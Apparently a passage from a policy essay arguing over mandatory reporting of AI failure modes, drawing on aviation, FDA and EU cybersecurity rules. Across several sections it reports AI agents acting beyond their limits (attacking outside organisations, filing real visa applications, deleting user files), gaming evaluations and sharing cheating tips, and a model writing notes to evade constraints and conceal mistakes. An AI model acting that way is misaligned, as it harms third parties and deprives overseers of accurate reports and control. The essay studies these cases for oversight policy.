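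A standing NHTSA order required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Cruise's first reports described the collision but not the dragging, although staff already knew about it. The day after the crash, Cruise met the California DMV and played a video of it, but nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to show the full video, that a poor internet connection probably interfered, and that the company had intended to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency.

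Honesty aside, the omission mattered because Cruise reported the collision but left out the failure mode, which was that the car drove on with somebody underneath. Cruise's other cars shared that fault. A human driver had caused the original accident, so a regulator who read only about the collision could take it for bad luck.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change what they did after a crash. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, as well as $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were small for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion, and losing the permits was surely the more serious punishment. General Motors stopped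 funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. A state office that receives AI incident reports but can't restrict a model has no threat comparable to suspending a permit.

### Medical devices

American law on medical devices comes closer to a duty to report failure modes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a device, including many programs that help doctors diagnose disease. Under part 803 of its device rules, a manufacturer must report any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The report is due within 30 calendar days of the manufacturer becoming aware of the malfunction. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

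If the clinics' summariser counted as a medical device and a nurse noticed a missing allergy in time, FDA rules would probably require the manufacturer to report the omission even though the patient was unharmed. Under SB 53, the developer would probably have nothing to report even if the patient died. Under the FDA rules, the manufacturer would still have to judge what would be likely to happen if the omission recurred, and it could make the same mistake Boeing made with the MD-11.

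Under Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. This prevents some of the unreported fixes that are possible with hosted software. A correction can be a change to the device, a new label, an inspection or the monitoring of patients, so the remedy can include going back to patients whom the fault has already affected. If a company refuses to act on a device that could seriously injure or kill people, the FDA can order it to stop distribution and notify doctors, and can then order a recall.

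In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall records for 950 devices the agency had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

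These numbers show that an existing recall system can process hundreds of AI products. They are weaker evidence of how often the AI itself fails, because the FDA's list includes scanners and other machines in which AI is one component, and a recall may concern another part. Some of the 890 devices without a recall may also have faults.

People also broadly agree on what cars and medical devices are for, an advantage that a general-purpose model lacks. A robotaxi that passes a bus with flashing lights has broken a traffic law, and the buses in Austin have cameras that record the violation. A medical device has performance specifications, and FDA staff who know the field can compare a report with them. If a doctor pastes a 300-page record into an ordinary chatbot, the same model may drop the same allergy, but its developer did not sell it as a medical device and set no specification for summarising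 records.

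## The argument for a duty to report, premise by premise

The argument for making AI developers report known failure modes has four premises:

1. Developers know of serious failure modes that nobody else knows about.
2. Without a duty, they will not reliably tell anyone who could act.
3. A duty would not make them look for fewer failures or write less down.
4. Somebody who receives the report can use it to reduce harm.

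If all four premises are true of some kind of failure, requiring reports of it will prevent harm. The conclusion is that the law should require those reports, provided the harm prevented is worth the burden of reporting. A premise can hold for one kind of failure and not for another. For example, a developer may be the only party that knows its model leaves out drug allergies, but it may find out that its agents have been posting on someone's website only after everyone else has.

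### What only developers know

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour it had found in its models during training or evaluation. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes an unreleased model that left itself notes for later in its work. In 27 cases the notes included instructions to disregard its normal constraints and feel no obligation to be subservient. During the training of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found notes with instructions to conceal the model's mistakes. These notes were in the records of OpenAI's training runs, where people outside the company had no way to find them.

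A developer can also discover failures in ordinary use that users have missed. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method in which one model reads real conversations and looks for subtle signs in people's reactions that another model did something wrong. The method can identify misbehaviour that the user isn't aware of.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, keeps a public list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 24 incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had described in their own publications and two that companies shared anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

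Outsiders have a better chance of discovering a failure when a model acts on other people's systems, because it leaves traces there. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German site for software developers. The agents had been swapping tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains that the researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Within days, according to Fortune (2026), researchers had also found agents using other sites and searching the web for exposed passcodes to reuse. Outside testing companies also identified two incidents that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August.

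Sometimes the public knows about a failure mode but not how severe it is. When Anthropic investigated its models' attacks on outside organisations during tests, it found two recurring faults. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. A careful reader would have known about these faults without knowing how severe they could become.

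So premise 1 is clearly true of what happens inside training runs and of faults that users can't see, but only partly true of agents acting freely on the internet.

### How long voluntary disclosure takes

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that a model in testing had filed real applications for American visas. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published an account the next day. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were not compromised.

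The false tip to the Philadelphia police in July looks like the same kind of failure. The model wrote that it might have information about a homicide and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic's report described four kinds of behaviour, one of which was submitting forms that the model should not have submitted. If staff had noticed the visa application in May and recognised the pattern, they might have prevented the July tip and the 19 applications in August. After finding these cases, Anthropic restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

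The delays in this and other cases vary a great deal.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face contained it on 16 July 2026 | 21 July, publicly | 5 days |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | August 2026 | 8 October, to the State Department | 1 to 2 months |
| Anthropic model sends false police tip | July 2026 | 7 October, to the police | 2 to 3 months |
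| OpenAI agents take over the wiki | From 24 May 2026 | 5 September, publicly | 3½ months |
| Anthropic model files first visa application | May 2026 | 8 October, to the State Department | 4 to 5 months |
| OpenAI model uploads a file to the public internet to have something to cite | October 2025 | 16 September 2026, publicly | 11 months |
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters are off for some traffic | May 2025 to April 2026 | 14 August 2026, publicly | 15 months from the start, 4 from the end |

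The filters in the last row are programs meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a gap in their coverage, disclosed in a long risk report whose other contents had attracted most of the attention. This gap is the only entry that is plainly a failure mode, a persistent weakness in a safeguard rather than something a model did.

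These delays overstate how much time a reporting duty could have saved, because each includes the time the developer took to notice the problem. For the police tip, a duty could have saved only a week or two. The wiki case is probably different. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the posts. The company denied that its lawyers had pressed staff to keep quiet.

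The delay was shortest for the one event that the victim had already detected. One case is weak evidence, but the wiki fits the same pattern, since OpenAI acknowledged it the day after outsiders published their findings.

OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Under its new framework, any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosure. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, often involving third parties, will take longer. If OpenAI keeps to this framework, it will usually publish sooner than California's law requires a confidential report, and its disclosures will cover many events that no state law does. But OpenAI decides which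 cases qualify, and it can change the framework at any time.

The White House has since tried to go further. Its Super Intelligence Force (the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI) announced after Anthropic's disclosure that all AI companies must report and remedy incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the announcement, which specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Hoefer adds that the federal agencies' voluntary guidance covers near misses, as well as significant actions that a model takes against its operator's controls without being instructed to, even if no one outside is affected. That definition is much wider than California's.

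Developers therefore disclose quite a lot without a duty to do so. But they don't disclose reliably, which supports premise 2, and we can't learn from the record which failures they have withheld.

### Why a company might stay silent

A company that discloses a failure bears most of the burden, while others get most of the benefit. Competitors can check their own models for the same fault, and neither the State Department nor the Philadelphia police paid Anthropic for protecting them. A company that searches hard for failures and publishes them may also seem more dangerous than a rival that does neither.

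Hiding a failure can also cost a company money if it gets caught. Suppose disclosing the failure would cost $10 million in lost sales and legal fees, and getting caught hiding it would cost $50 million. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 5. The chance is surely higher than that when agents post thousands of messages on a public website. If a model writes odd notes to itself in a training run, the chance of getting caught is roughly the chance that an employee talks.

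Developers can also have stranger motives for limiting publicity about a failure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI kept an earlier description of a misbehaving internal model off its official social media account because it feared that people would take the story for self-promotion, since a frightening model can look powerful.

The main counter-argument is that the law needn't require reporting because customers already penalise developers who stay silent. Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), explained why this might happen. Suppose three developers sell record summarisers that omit an allergy from 1, 5 and 9 of every thousand long records. If all three stay silent, buyers assume the average of 5, so the best developer gains by publishing its figure.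 Buyers then assume that the other two average 7, so the developer with 5 publishes as well. Only the worst developer is still silent, and buyers can infer from this that its rate is 9.

This depends on buyers knowing that the silent company has a figure to publish. With AI they usually don't, because a developer that says nothing about how its model handles long medical records may never have tested it on any. Buyers must also be able to trust a published figure and care about the harm. A clinic has reason to care if a model drops allergies from a record, but a customer who uses a model to write code has little reason to care that it once filed visa applications.

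### How a duty could reduce testing

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell model a company that can pay to test how risky its product is. Customers can't tell whether the company has tested, and they pay less for a product they believe to be dangerous. Under mandatory disclosure, the company must reveal whatever it has learned, but it has nothing to reveal if it hasn't tested. Under voluntary disclosure, it can publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones.

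For a given amount of testing, compulsory disclosure is better because customers learn more. But companies test more when disclosure is voluntary, because a bad result hurts them less, so either rule can be better overall.

In an invented example, 100 developers each sell a record summariser, and half of the products are safe. A safe product is worth $100 to a clinic, and a risky one is worth $70 because it causes $30 of harm on average. Testing costs $4 per customer for 50 of the developers. It costs the other 50 $40 per customer, which is too much under either rule.

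Under compulsory disclosure, a developer that tests its product can charge $100 if the product is safe and $70 if it isn't. The two results are equally likely, so the average price is $85, or $81 after paying $4 for the test. No developer tests, because an untested product has an even chance of being safe and also sells for $85.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and the 50 developers with cheap tests use them. On average, 25 find that their product is safe and publish the result. The other 25 stay silent, as do the 50 that never tested. Of these 75 developers' products, 50 are risky, so clinics expect $20 of harm from each and pay $80 for it.

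| | Price after a good result | Price after a bad result | Average, less $4 for the test | Price without testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory disclosure | $100 | $70 | $81 | $85 |
| Voluntary disclosure | $100 | $80 | $86 | $80 |

Testing now yields a net gain of $6 per customer. Clinics learn that 25 of the products are safe, whereas they learn nothing about any of the products under the compulsory rule.

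Liability can change the result. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, regardless of fault, they would gain nothing by hiding a risk. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then work equally well. If developers had to pay only when they were careless, the problem would remain.

The example leaves out repairs. Suppose a developer that finds the fault can fix it for $10 per customer and prove that it has. Even under compulsory disclosure, it then earns $100 if the product was safe and $90 if it wasn't. The average is $95, or $91 after paying for the test, which is more than the $85 it earns by not testing. Premise 3 is therefore most doubtful for faults that are expensive to fix or whose repair is hard to verify. Retraining a model can be expensive, and it can be hard to verify that it worked.

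The model also assumes that disclosure affects the price customers pay, so it applies most directly to publication. A confidential report to a regulator would not lower the price by itself, though a developer might fear what the regulator or a plaintiff would do with it.

It is also unclear how much developers look for failures when no reporting duty discourages them. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its records and found that its own models had attacked three organisations during tests. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asked whether anyone had observed unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had kept network logs of the tests, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The company's first response had not answered these questions. If nobody was reading the logs under a voluntary system, a reporting duty could hardly have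 reduced the amount of review.

### Requiring tests and records

The obvious reply to Polinsky and Shavell is to require testing as well as disclosure. In the example, if all 100 developers had to test and disclose, clinics would know which 50 products were safe. Testing would cost half of the developers $4 per customer and the other half $40. Since $40 exceeds the $30 of harm a risky product causes, a sensible rule would not require every developer to run every possible test.

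Aviation mostly works this way. The manufacturer must test a design before the FAA approves it, and the European rules also require a system for collecting and analysing reports from service. The duty to report defects is in addition to these requirements. If AI law copied only the duty to report, it would leave out the requirements that protect premise 3. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke failures. The three state laws leave the choice of tests largely to the developer.

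A developer could satisfy a testing rule with tests it expects to pass. A regulator can make this harder by specifying some of the tests, letting outsiders run them, or comparing what the developer found before release with what users found afterwards. None of these measures is foolproof, particularly for a model with thousands of uses.

Records need separate treatment, because staff can test thoroughly and still avoid writing down what they think. The voluntary federal guidance, as Hoefer describes it, recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that cannot be altered undetected, and investigate root causes. Even if a law made the logs compulsory, engineers could still avoid putting worrying interpretations into emails that a plaintiff may later read, so some of the protection has to come from giving them less reason to fear doing so.

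### Protecting those who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain because of the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976, exists to circulate that kind of warning. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days, it did not involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

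In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, recalls using the system after he clipped a corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguish "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nobody was hurt, and others might never have learned of the ambiguity if he had expected a fine for reporting it.

The Linux Foundation has proposed SAFE, an exchange for reports of AI security incidents. Accascina likes the idea but points out that participating companies would run it, with governments as observers, so it would have no equivalent of NASA. Accascina suggests that, by default, individual reports should be confidential and the lessons public.

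A reader, Justin Flores, replied that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of containment failures. Flores also noted that air traffic controllers can see without a report that an aircraft is in the wrong place, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteered.

ASRS offers immunity to individuals, not to manufacturers, who have a separate, compulsory duty to report under section 21.3 and are promised nothing in return. The closest AI equivalent would be a channel that let an engineer or contract tester tell a neutral body about a failure without risking their job. It would help when a company discourages staff from speaking, or when a worrying observation gets lost on its way up, as happened with the crack in the MD-11's lug. It would do less to encourage the company itself to report.

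For companies, the usual tool is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a prompt and candid report, or not to use it fully, to punish the reporter. The FAA has one for airlines that disclose their own violations, and Southwest used it in March 2007 to report the missed fuselage inspections. The airline indicated that it had stopped the violation, as the programme required, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying the aircraft for days. A safe harbour for AI would need someone other than the official who receives the report to check that the developer has acted.

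European aviation law is meant to separate reporting from liability more generally. Under a 2014 regulation, authorities may not use occurrence reports to attribute blame, and, subject to their criminal law, countries must not prosecute inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report. Staff lose protection if they commit wilful misconduct or seriously disregard an obvious risk. American medical-device rules offer narrower protection, under which a manufacturer's report does not count as an admission that its device caused the harm.

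The same distinction could work for AI. A patient who was hurt because an AI system left out an allergy could still sue and use any evidence obtained elsewhere, but could not use the developer's report as an admission of fault. Developers would have less incentive to stay ignorant of faults, but could still be held liable for them. The rule would make some lawsuits harder to win. Its protection should not extend to a developer that reported a fault and then did nothing about it.

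The Future Society, an AI policy group, thinks reporting might reduce legal risk even without special protection. Its director of US AI governance, Caroline Jeanmarie, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that a company could show it had been diligent if it reported incidents and made improvements. That is true of companies that fix the faults they find, but the same records would show a lack of diligence if a company knew about a serious fault and left it alone.

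### Who can use the report

When a developer runs the model itself, as with the most common kind of AI product, it can repair the fault without telling anybody. That seems to make premise 4 false for these products, but the repair doesn't help people who have already relied on bad outputs, or users of another company's model with the same weakness.

Anthropic's search of its records is good evidence that other developers can use a report. OpenAI's disclosure concerned its own agents, but within days it had prompted Anthropic to find three cases of its own. A detailed report can help more directly, because another company could use it to build tests for similar failures. After pausing an internal model because of its behaviour, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into tests and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

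In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that information about risks and safeguards be shared only among developers that contribute their own, and that commercially sensitive details of training go only to government. Restricting access to contributors gives companies a reason to join voluntarily. It would not suit an urgent warning, because the users in danger may be those of a company that has shared nothing.

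Warnings to users seem less dependable. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarises reports from developers whose files and databases the model deleted without permission, although OpenAI had warned of the risk beforehand. The warning may have prevented some data loss, but it still left each user to remember to limit the model's access and keep backups every time, whereas a technical block in the product would have needed only one company to act.

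Such a block is often feasible. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial production. But these methods offer much less protection once somebody has downloaded and altered the weights, because fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into the model itself.

A regulator can use a report only if its staff understand it. Kolt and colleagues list four things a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The FAA has the authority but has been short of experts in its own risk method. The American state offices that receive AI reports have no authority to order a repair, so even an excellent analyst there could do little more than pass a report on.

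Too many reports can make even a competent regulator less effective. Suppose a regulator can investigate 100 reports a year and chooses them at random. If a narrow duty produces 200 reports, 10 of them about serious faults, the regulator would find 5 of those faults on average. If a broader duty produces 2,000 reports, 15 of them about serious faults, it would find 0.75. To find as many as before, it would have to be nearly seven times better than chance at choosing reports. The FAA faces this problem with Boeing's 4,000 or so reports a year. Software may help with the sorting, since METR already uses an AI agent to search public documents for incidents, but a sorting program can only work with what the developer has written.

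Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and collect information of little use. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. The burden is heaviest for small firms because much of the cost is fixed. If compliance takes three employees at $200,000 a year each, the total is $600,000, which is 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 12% for one with $5 million.

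This argument supports short forms and a narrow list of reportable failures better than it supports exempting small companies altogether. Section 21.3 has no exemption for small manufacturers, since a defective part is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. A five-person firm that sells summarisers to hospitals could hurt more people than a large firm whose model writes advertising.

Limiting the duty to critical incidents would also lose most of the aviation rule's value. Jeanmarie proposes compulsory reports for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary ones for near misses. Under that proposal, a developer that knew its model omitted patients' allergies would not have to tell anyone until a patient died. A better way to limit the number of reports is to require one for each serious failure mode, including those that have not yet hurt anyone.

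### Which failures the argument covers

The four premises hold to different degrees for different failures.

| Kind of failure | Does only the developer know? | Will it tell without a duty? | Could a duty discourage looking? | Who can use a report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents act on other people's systems | Often not for long | Sometimes, especially if outsiders may find out | Less so if the law requires logs | The affected organisations and other developers |
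| Faults in use that users can't see, such as dropped allergies | Usually | Not reliably | Yes, unless the law requires some testing | Deployers, their users and a regulator in that field |
| Misbehaviour seen only in training | Yes | OpenAI now publishes some cases | Yes, unless the law requires tests and records | Mainly other developers |
| Faults the developer sincerely thinks harmless | It has the facts but misjudges them | Probably not | Probably not much | An expert who sees the observations behind the judgement |
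| Faults nobody has noticed | No | It can't | Yes, by leaving them unnoticed | Nobody yet |

The second row makes the strongest case for a legal duty, provided that the duty comes with testing. The developer knows about a fault that a clinic can't easily discover, and a clinic that receives a plain description of it can respond by reading long records itself. The voluntary disclosures of 2026 also contain little about this kind of failure. Most of them concern models that deceived their developers or acted outside their limits, and OpenAI built its new framework around that kind of misbehaviour. A model that leaves things out of a medical record attracts less attention, and its developer could follow the framework without mentioning the omissions.

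## Whether reporting undisclosed flaws creates new dangers

Describing a cracked wing spar in an airworthiness directive doesn't make it more dangerous. The description doesn't affect how fast the crack grows, and a saboteur who can reach the aircraft has easier ways to damage it. But attackers can exploit some flaws in AI models, and a good description of such a flaw may be all they need. Aviation regulators face this problem only occasionally, as with the lavatory oxygen generators, and when they do, they send the directive only to the people who must act on it.

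### Failures that need an adversary

Whether a failure mode calls for secrecy depends partly on whether someone who would gain from the failure could create the conditions for it. Nobody has much to gain from making a clinic's model drop a patient's allergies, so that failure would be accidental. But if a law firm reviews contracts with the same model, and it also overlooks clauses after page 200, the other side in a negotiation could exploit the fault by padding the contract and putting an unwelcome clause on page 230.

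| Failure mode | Who could cause it on purpose? | Who could use a warning to protect themselves? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of long medical records omit allergies | Nobody with much to gain | Clinics, by reading long records themselves |
| Contract reviews miss clauses after page 200 | The other party to the contract | Law firms, by reading the last pages |
| Hidden text in an uploaded record exposes patients' data | Anyone who can get a record uploaded | Clinics, by refusing files from outside |
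| A prompt defeats the safeguards against helping with weapons | Any user | Almost nobody except developers |

Keeping the allergy fault secret protects only the developer's reputation, and bad summaries continue every week it stays secret. The contract fault is less clear-cut, but a notice sent directly to law firms would still do more good than harm. The case for secrecy is strongest for the prompt that defeats safeguards, because attackers can use the warning until the developer fixes the model and potential victims can't act on it.

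Describing an AI model's failure, even an accidental one, might also make that failure slightly more common in later models, a danger with no parallel in aircraft. Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include accounts of how earlier models misbehaved. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), by Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this effect. Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task by cheating. The researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to do this but gave no demonstrations. The models became more likely to cheat, although further training of the usual kind removed the most serious effects. This is a reason for care with widely copied public accounts, but it hardly applies to a confidential report.

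### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Software makers have dealt with exploitable flaws for decades. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected hardware, such as routers, to report some of these flaws to public authorities.

The duty to report applies when a manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor has used a flaw in its product to breach somebody's security, as the European Union describes in the act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles). If researchers find a flaw through good-faith testing and nobody has attacked it, the manufacturer need not report it.

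Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, sets out the deadlines, which run from when the manufacturer becomes aware:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into their software updates. The final report on such an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

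The report goes to the national incident response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a customer complaint or a media report can trigger the reporting deadline, but manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws.

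This duty is much narrower than section 21.3, which requires a manufacturer to report a dangerous defect before it has hurt anyone. The narrower trigger makes sense for exploitable flaws, because once criminals are using a flaw, secrecy has partly failed and a confidential report adds less danger. It would make little sense for the allergy fault, which can cause harm without an attacker.

### What a store of unfixed flaws attracts

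In October 2023, while the act was still a draft, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro asked the EU to reconsider its disclosure requirements, according to the digital rights group EFF. In their letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that dozens of government agencies would have a real-time database of unfixed flaws, which thieves could steal and governments could use for spying. The experts also feared that manufacturers would become less welcoming to outside researchers if each flaw they reported triggered government notifications.

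The letter pointed out that attackers had already stolen vulnerabilities from well-protected government bodies, though it gave no examples. The best-known case is EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency developed to exploit a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later it helped the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world and disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many computers didn't have it.

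A regulator would hold reports of flaws rather than a working attack tool like EternalBlue, so a closer case is the theft disclosed in 2015 by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. An intruder had read restricted entries in Mozilla's bug tracker, including reports of 53 severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them, but it believed the intruder had used one of the others to attack Firefox users.

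The Mozilla theft also shows that manufacturers keep records of flaws even without a reporting duty, so a duty adds copies to a store that already exists. Suppose each office holding a report has a 1% chance of a leak in any year, independently of the others. If all 27 national teams and ENISA hold the report, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.99^28, or about 25%. If the manufacturer fixes the flaw in nine days, however, the chance of a leak before the fix is about 0.7%.

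The 1% is a guess, but the calculation suggests that the time to a fix matters as much as the number of recipients. AI developers may do worse than software makers here, since retraining a model to resist a jailbreak can take far longer than nine days and may not work. But once the developer of a hosted model has a fix, every user gets it, while ordinary software stays exposed for longer. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems.

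### China's 48-hour rule

Most of the evidence about state use of reported flaws comes from China. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, companies doing business there must report a software vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain in *Sleight of hand* that this duty applies even if no patch exists and no attack has occurred. The rules also forbid researchers to publish code showing how to exploit a flaw, or to publish details before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

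A report must include the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics and potential harm, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still describes the two-day deadline as current. One of the ministry's databases accepts reports about AI products, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing launches websites reporting cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

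The ministry passes reports to the police ministry and to a national emergency response centre. Cary and Del Rosso found that the centre's partners, which can receive its vulnerability data, include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner is a military contractor connected to the hacking of an American health insurer.

*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes that China's security ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Some of the evidence is older than the 2021 rules. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found statistical signs that the ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws, probably so that its hackers could use them first. In 2022 Microsoft reported that hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws,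 and called the new rules a likely cause. *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022), published in The Strategist, took this to mean that fears of stockpiling had probably come true. Cary and Del Rosso are more cautious because Microsoft had less than a year of data.

They also present their own evidence on industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants. One public Chinese database listed a few hundred flaws in these systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws it received, the manufacturers would have released patches and the database would have listed the flaws, though later than before. At least one foreign company also said that it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry but not hearing about any that other people had found.

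An intelligence service that hacks foreign targets can get the reports filed under the 2021 rules, and it would be strange if it didn't use them. But none of this proves that a particular reported flaw was used in an attack.

The rules may also help China defend its networks. If security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists, although Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm this access. They still advised the United States against copying the system, because American manufacturers were fixing reported flaws in about nine days and the government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks in that time. This argument is weaker for AI, since a fix can take longer and a regulator could ask other developers to test for the same weakness.

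The United States also exploits some undisclosed flaws. It has a process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws its agencies find, which Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes as generally favouring disclosure. But agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret, as they did with the one EternalBlue exploited.

### The safeguards Europe adopted

The experts' letter asked the EU to require reports only after a fix was public, exempt good-faith research and ban the use of reports for spying. The EU granted the exemption but kept the 24-hour deadline, so manufacturers still report flaws they haven't fixed. Under Article 16 of the act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), authorities may share information about an unfixed flaw only with those who need to know.

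The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the first national team delay sending a report to the others. The danger of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and restrictions on how recipients handle the report must not be enough to contain it. One of four further conditions must also hold:

- the manufacturer expects to have a fix or other protective measure within 72 hours (if it misses this, the team must share the report)
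- the report contains enough to build an exploit
- the other teams can protect people with only part of the report
- the flaw came through a confidential disclosure process that is still under way.

A team can also withhold a report from a counterpart that has been hacked or can't keep secrets, and can stop using the reporting platform if somebody breaks into it. In particularly exceptional cases, even ENISA receives only general information about the product and the exploit.

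These safeguards are a sensible response to the fear of theft. They do less to limit governments' own use of the reported flaws, because the regulation controls who receives a report and when, but not what a government does with a report it has properly received. The national team that receives the report first is also a government body, and the manufacturer can't withhold the report from it. The platform has been running for less than three months, too short to judge whether the safeguards work.

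Longpre and colleagues avoided a central store of voluntary AI reports by designing a form, FLARE-AI, that lets people create a report without the system keeping a copy. A regulator can't do the same, because it has to keep old reports to notice when several failures are related. Nobody noticed that connection in the case of the MD-11's bearings. A regulator could, however, remove the technical details of a flaw from its main database and keep them offline.

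### What the public can find out

California exempts three kinds of document from its public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from their own use of models, and employees' whistleblower reports. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York and Illinois also exempt incident reports. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

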